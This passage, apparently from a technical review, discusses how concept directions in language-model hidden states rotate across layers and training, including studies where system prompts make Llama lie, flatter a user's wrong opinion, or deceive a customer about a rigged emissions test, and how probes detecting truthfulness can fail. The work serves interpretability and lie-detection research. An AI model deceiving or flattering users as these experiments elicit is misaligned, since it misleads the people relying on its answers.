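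Abrahao also checked the proved minimum on 286 pairs of tokens, and it held for all of them. This adds little support, because it must hold if the estimates are accurate. The variance of the score difference correlated with the information at 0.94, but both come from the same scores. A stronger test used information measured in one model to predict the spread in another, with parts of speech as the categories. The correlation was positive in all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median of 0.76. This makes it unlikely that the relation is an artefact of one model's geometry, but the models all read the same text, and nobody changed the information to see whether the spread would change too.

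Weight decay penalises the squared length of every row of the unembedding matrix, so a mean row of a given length incurs three times the penalty in a category with 300 tokens as in one with 100. Abrahao proves that, in an idealised problem with two categories, the length of each category's mean row is inversely proportional to its number of tokens. Larger categories did have shorter mean rows in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of categories, but the effect was much weaker than in the idealised case, and other features of training could contribute to it.

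### How the shares move during training

Abrahao also followed the shares across training checkpoints. In Pythia, the share between categories starts at about 3 percent and jumps between steps 32 and 64. It peaks at 15 to 21 percent within the first 512 steps, then falls to about 6 percent between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it later rises again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, for example from 6.5 to 11.4 percent in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-1B, it does not recover and ends at 4.6 percent, and Abrahao doesn't know why.

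The share of variance among states with the same next token moves the other way, dipping to about 67 percent during the early peak and then climbing above 83 percent. The model first separates broad kinds of next token. Differences between contexts then take up more of the variance while the model's predictions keep improving.

For a second test, Abrahao fixed four criteria in advance and applied them to OLMo-2-1B, which met three. The share between categories was 20.1 percent after about 1 billion tokens of training, 8.3 percent after 21 billion and 12.4 percent after 1.3 trillion, then fell to 10.8 percent after 4 trillion. The fourth criterion required CDNV to rise by at least 30 percent from its early minimum, but it rose by only 21 percent.

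The method could exaggerate the late recovery. Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the final checkpoint, so their share of the variance may rise only because later checkpoints are more similar to the final one. Part-of-speech categories avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model. With them, the share in OLMo-2-1B still peaked at 12.8 percent, fell to 5.0 and recovered to 8.4, so the clustering can't fully explain the recovery.

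In Pythia, the early peak comes just before or at the start of the period when He and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix reorganised most. They trained probes on the matrix's rows in Pythia-160M to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 became decodable by step 1,000, and for 33 of them decodability improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Broad categories of next token therefore emerge in the hidden states and the unembedding matrix at around the same time, within the first 1 percent of training.

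## How task directions rotate between layers

A linear probe can identify a label equally well at two layers while relying on completely different directions, so the accuracy of probes retrained at each layer doesn't show whether the direction has changed. Several studies have therefore compared the directions themselves, or tested a probe from one layer or context in another. They found that the directions for many concepts rotate across layers, and that the direction separating true from false statements rotates differently when a prompt tells the model to lie.

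### A turn in two dimensions

Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers. At an early layer, the states for true statements lie around (2, 0) and those for false statements around (−2, 0), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe trained here uses only the sign of the first number. Later layers then turn the line between the two centres without moving them closer together:

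| Turn | Accuracy of the early probe | Accuracy of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 180° | 2.3% | 97.7% |

After a 90-degree turn, the centres are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the first number contains only noise. After a 180-degree turn, the early probe almost always gives the wrong label, although reversing its output would restore its accuracy. In both cases the classes are as far apart as before, so silhouette scores and shares of variance wouldn't change.

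*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows that, for two equal, round Gaussian classes, if the direction separating them rotates by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation. In real models, distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, rotated a safety-related direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. The rule predicts that a probe from the original model would keep 82 to 86 percent of the separation, but the probe kept 88 to 98 percent, so the angle alone doesn't determine how well a probe transfers.

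Whether an old probe still works after a turn also depends on what caused the turn. Suppose a layer leaves the old component of the label in place and adds a new one at right angles, three times as long. The line between the class means turns by 72 degrees. The old probe now captures only 32 percent of the separation between the means, but that separation is 3.2 times as large, so the probe works exactly as well as before. It would fail only if later layers canceled or reversed the old component, or added noise along it.

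### Directions at different depths

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far the directions for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, turn in 29 models. At each layer, a concept's direction is the average last-token hidden state for sentences that express the concept minus the average for matched sentences that don't. Henry divided each network into regions around the layers where the hidden states of the two sets of sentences separate best, and compared the direction at the start of a region with the direction at its end.

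The average cosine similarity was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970. However, Henry used the absolute value of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

Directions taken just after a region outperformed those from its peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. When Henry compared them with directions from other layers at a similar depth, they did better in only 263, which is no better than chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from using later layers rather than from waiting until the direction stops turning.

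*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B to predict how strongly the model preferred different tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. The probes' predictions correlated with held-out preferences at about 0.6 as early as layer 2 and at up to 0.835 near the middle of the network. But the probe directions in layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to those in layers 29 to 59, and probes from either group transferred poorly to the other. From about layer 26 onwards, probes trained at one layer worked well at the other layers in that range.

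This is consistent with a single representation rotating, but doesn't prove it. An early probe might predict preferences from a task's topic, while a late one might use the model's evaluation of the task. The angle between probes can also be misleading. In the same study, probes trained while the model played different personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, yet their predictions of the other personas' preferences had a correlation of about 0.44 with the true values. Class means avoid some of this ambiguity because they don't depend on which of many equally good probes training finds.

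### Honest and lying instructions

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared directions under two instructions at the same layer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country", with a system prompt that asked for either honest answers or lies. For each instruction, the factuality direction at layer $\ell$ is

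$$d_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{true statement}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{false statement})$$

The labels refer to whether the statement is true, not to what the model answers. If $c_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the honest and lying directions, the rotation metric is

$$r = \max_{i \in \text{first half},\; j \in \text{second half}} (c_i - c_j)$$

The metric is 0 if the similarity never falls and 2 if the directions go from parallel to opposite. If both directions rotate together, $c_\ell$ doesn't change, so the metric measures only their rotation relative to each other.

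Yang and colleagues found two stages. In the first, true and false statements separated into clusters along nearly parallel directions under the honest and lying instructions. From around layer 9 of 32, the lying direction rotated away from the honest one, becoming perpendicular to it and then, in later layers, nearly opposite. Linear classifiers trained separately for each instruction could still distinguish true statements from false ones, but a late-layer classifier trained only on honest prompts would tend to swap the two labels on lying prompts.

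They ran three other comparisons:

- **Sycophancy:** the user states a wrong opinion, and the system prompt tells the model to agree.
- **Spatial perspective:** Alice and Bob sit facing each other, with a plant on one side of Alice. The model says which side the plant is on for Alice in one condition and for Bob in the other. The direction separates left from right.
- **Hallucination:** statements that the model judges correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts, compared with statements that it gets wrong in at least 8 of 10. No prompt asks for a changed answer, so Yang and colleagues used this as a negative control.

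To test for chance effects, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times within each system prompt and recomputed the metric.

| Comparison | System prompts | Average rotation metric | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and spatial perspective are clear. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues report the same two stages across a wide range of prompts, but about 63 percent of the shuffles produced a metric at least as high. Their test therefore gives no evidence that the drop depends on whether the statements are true. The hallucination control gave a significant result.

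The metric may be part of the problem. It selects the largest drop among all pairs of early and late layers, so noise tends to raise it. It also reaches 1 when two directions go from parallel to perpendicular, which could happen if different system prompts make the hidden states less similar in deeper layers. The curve of $c_\ell$ is more informative, because only a clearly negative value indicates a reversal. In the hallucination control, the curves showed no consistent change from parallel to opposite. True and false statements were also less well separated there and formed curved patterns, which a single direction describes poorly.

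Another weakness of the sycophancy prompts is that the user's opinion is always wrong, so it contains the word "False" when the statement is true and "True" when the statement is false. A classifier could use this word alone to separate true statements from false ones, even if the model had not recalled the fact.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. OLMo was less reliable at following the instruction to lie, and its rotation pattern was noisier. The main analysis excludes trials where the model fails to follow the instruction, so a low success rate also leaves fewer hidden states for estimating each mean.

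The two directions also rotated away from each other when the prompt gave the model a reason to lie without instructing it to. In one example, the model played a Volkswagen salesperson answering a customer's question about a rigged emissions test.

### Attention heads that affect both

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues ran the model on honest prompts and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on lying prompts. Most heads had little effect on the answer, and the few with the largest effect were in layers 13 to 15. They then replaced the outputs of up to 30 of the most influential heads together. This moved both the answer and the rotation metric towards their values for lying, and a handful of heads accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Replacing the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either.

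Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lying share some cause, but say their results don't directly show that one produces the other. If the average outputs cover both true and false statements, they can't indicate whether a particular statement is true. They can carry only what the lying prompts share, such as the instruction, which later layers then combine with the fact. This would resemble the transplanted task vectors of Hendel and colleagues.

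However, these heads can't explain how the rotation begins, because a head in layer 13 can't affect layer 9, where the directions start to separate. To test whether the rotation itself matters, researchers could restore the honest direction in the late layers of a lying run, without changing the heads, and check whether the model still lies.

### Whether late directions follow the answer

A simpler explanation is that the model never transforms its representation of the fact. It may just add its answer, which is the opposite of the fact when it lies. The four-state example shows how this would look. Let $s = \pm 1$ be whether the statement is true, and let $t = +1$ stand for honesty and $t = -1$ for lying. The answer is then $st$, and the hidden state is $(ps,\; qt,\; r\,st)$, where $r$ now stands for the strength of the answer, as before. The factuality direction under instruction $t$ is

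$$(2p,\; 0,\; 2rt)$$

and the cosine similarity between the honest and lying directions is

$$\frac{p^2 - r^2}{p^2 + r^2}$$

This is 1 at stages 1 and 2, where the answer is absent, and −0.8 at stage 3, where the answer dominates. The rotation metric would be 1.8, even though the component for the fact never changes direction. Some change of this kind is inevitable near the output, because the unembedding matrix can only produce "True" and "False" from different final states.

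Most of the tests by Yang and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from a real transformation of the fact. In the trials they kept, the answer always matches the fact under honest instructions and always contradicts it under instructions to lie. The spatial task has the same structure, because what is on Alice's left is on Bob's right. Replacing heads doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since anything that changes the answer should also change the answer component of the hidden state.

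Failed lies, where the model tells the truth despite the instruction to lie, are more informative. In these cases the answer matches the fact, so a direction that follows the answer shouldn't reverse. The rotation metric averaged 1.03 for failed lies and 1.45 for successful ones. This difference fits the simpler explanation that the direction follows the answer, but the failed lies cover only six system prompts, and a value near 1 may not indicate any reversal.

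The hallucination control suggests that late directions do not follow the model's answer. The model usually gets the hallucinated statements wrong, so late directions that followed its answer should be nearly opposite to those for known statements. Yang and colleagues saw no consistent reversal. But the two groups contain different statements, and the poor separation within the hallucinated group makes its direction unreliable.

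Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied the same Llama model. They found that linear probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" output under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, with the highest accuracy near layer 14. They propose that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which token the model selects. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and under any one instruction the model's answer and the statement's truth nearly determine each other, so an accurate probe could be using either.

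They also compared truthful and deceptive prompts using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many mostly inactive features. On simple statements about cities, the features changed most sharply around layers 10 to 15. Yang and colleagues found the start of the rotation and the most influential heads at close to the same depth, so the instruction probably begins to affect how the model processes the statement at about these layers.

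A probe trained on honest and lying prompts together, with the fact as its label, could distinguish the two explanations. If the late layers keep the fact and add the answer, the probe can use the fact component to predict the fact correctly under both instructions. If the late layers keep only the instruction and the answer, the hidden state is $(qt,\; r\,st)$, and a linear probe can't reliably recover the fact, just as it couldn't recover the answer at stage 2.

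### Testing a decoder in another condition

Directions can also change at a fixed layer when the context changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. Generic information that isn't relevant to the conversation mostly keeps its status.

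In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured whether a direction works across conditions. They gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of a learning game. Each trial shows the model one of four invented words, such as "baf", and the model has to choose left or right. The text then gives the correct choice and a reward of \$25 or \$5. Occasionally, without warning, the correct choice reverses for every word. A model that infers the reversal from one error can respond correctly to the other words before they appear under the new rule.

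Zeng and Wang used two measures that neuroscientists had developed for brain recordings. They grouped the hidden states into eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and reward. For a label that splits these into two sets of four:

1. **Cross-condition generalisation:** train a linear classifier on three conditions from each set, test it on the remaining two, and average the accuracy over all 16 choices.
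2. **Parallelism score:** pair each condition in one set with a condition in the other, and draw a vector between the means of each pair. Average the cosine similarity between these vectors, then take the highest average over all 24 ways of pairing.

At stage 3 of the four-state example, a classifier for the fact is always right when trained and tested under the same instruction, but always wrong when trained on honest states and tested on lying ones. Cross-condition generalisation therefore detects a reversal that ordinary decoding misses. The parallelism score can also miss it, because it uses whichever pairing of states gives the highest value. Pairing states within each instruction, the natural choice, gives −0.8, but pairing them across instructions gives 0, so the score is 0. If $q$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the score would be 0.98, even though the factuality direction would still reverse.

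Word identity was almost perfectly decodable and generalised across contexts whether or not the model inferred the change. Context was different. These are the results for the higher layers:

| Measure for context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.814 | 0.916 |
| Parallelism score | 0.451 | 0.534 |

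The context direction became more consistent with depth, while the lying direction reversed in Yang and colleagues' experiments. These findings are compatible because directions for different labels can differ in consistency. Forming the answer should still make the context direction somewhat less consistent, since a change of context moves the correct response from left to right for some words and from right to left for others. In line with this, both measures for context were higher before the current word appeared, when the model had no answer to form. Zeng and Wang also left out the final layer, where the output map shapes the hidden states most directly.

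Differences between sessions partly reflect differences between models, because larger models inferred the change more often and also tended to represent context more clearly. Training experiments avoid this problem, and in them, fine-tuning on other games raised the share of sessions with this inference from 16.2 to 76.1 percent and made context directions more consistent.

Zeng and Wang then trained models only to make the directions for context, response and reward parallel across conditions, not to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 percent. Training the lower layers this way had little effect, but accuracy on the first inference trial rose by 17 percentage points when the middle layers were trained and by 21 when the higher layers were. This is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry matters, but the training objective used the correct context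 and response labels, so some of the gain may come from learning to represent those labels at all. Training other models to make the same labels decodable, without requiring parallel directions, would separate the two effects.

### The path of a single prompt

To follow individual prompts instead of class means, Yang and colleagues projected each hidden state onto three directions: true versus false statements, honest versus lying instructions, and successful versus failed lies. A classifier using these projections across layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90 percent accuracy, where chance is 33 percent. On system prompts it hadn't seen, accuracy was 77 percent. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie reached 68 percent on the role-play prompts, compared with 82 percent for one trained on role-play. The projections therefore contain information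 that carries over between settings, though part of it concerns the instruction and not what the model does with it.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, describe the shape of a path without choosing labelled directions. If $v_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is the step that a layer adds, their first two measures are

$$\text{length} = \sum_\ell \lVert v_\ell \rVert, \qquad \text{curvature at } \ell = \arccos\frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert\, \lVert v_{\ell+1} \rVert}$$

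The convergence index is the average distance from prompts in one category to prompts outside it, minus the average distance within the category. A positive value means that prompts in the category are closer to each other, on average, than to prompts outside it.

The experiments used 150 short prompts on GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and usually averaged the hidden states over all tokens. Paths for multi-step reasoning prompts were longer than those for simple variations in wording, and turned by an average of 41 to 48 degrees per step, compared with 15 to 18 degrees. The convergence index for categories such as animals and vehicles peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle to late layers, and was close to 0 when the categories were random.

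Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation, but the prompt families also differ in wording and possibly in length. The measurements also average over tokens. If these models develop a very long vector at the first position, as other models do, that vector could dominate the average, and its growth and decline could account for much of the path. The caption of a plot showing how the two senses of ambiguous words move apart attributes its ratio of 6.5 to "mock data", while the text reports 5.6 for GPT-2. The measurements need independent replication before they can support general claims about depth.

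Curvature also doesn't measure how much a task direction rotates. Suppose the hidden state for true statements moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 1), while the one for false statements moves from (−1, 0) to (1, −1). Neither path curves, and the two states differ at every point. Yet the direction from false to true turns by 135 degrees, and a probe trained at the start would misclassify both states at the end.
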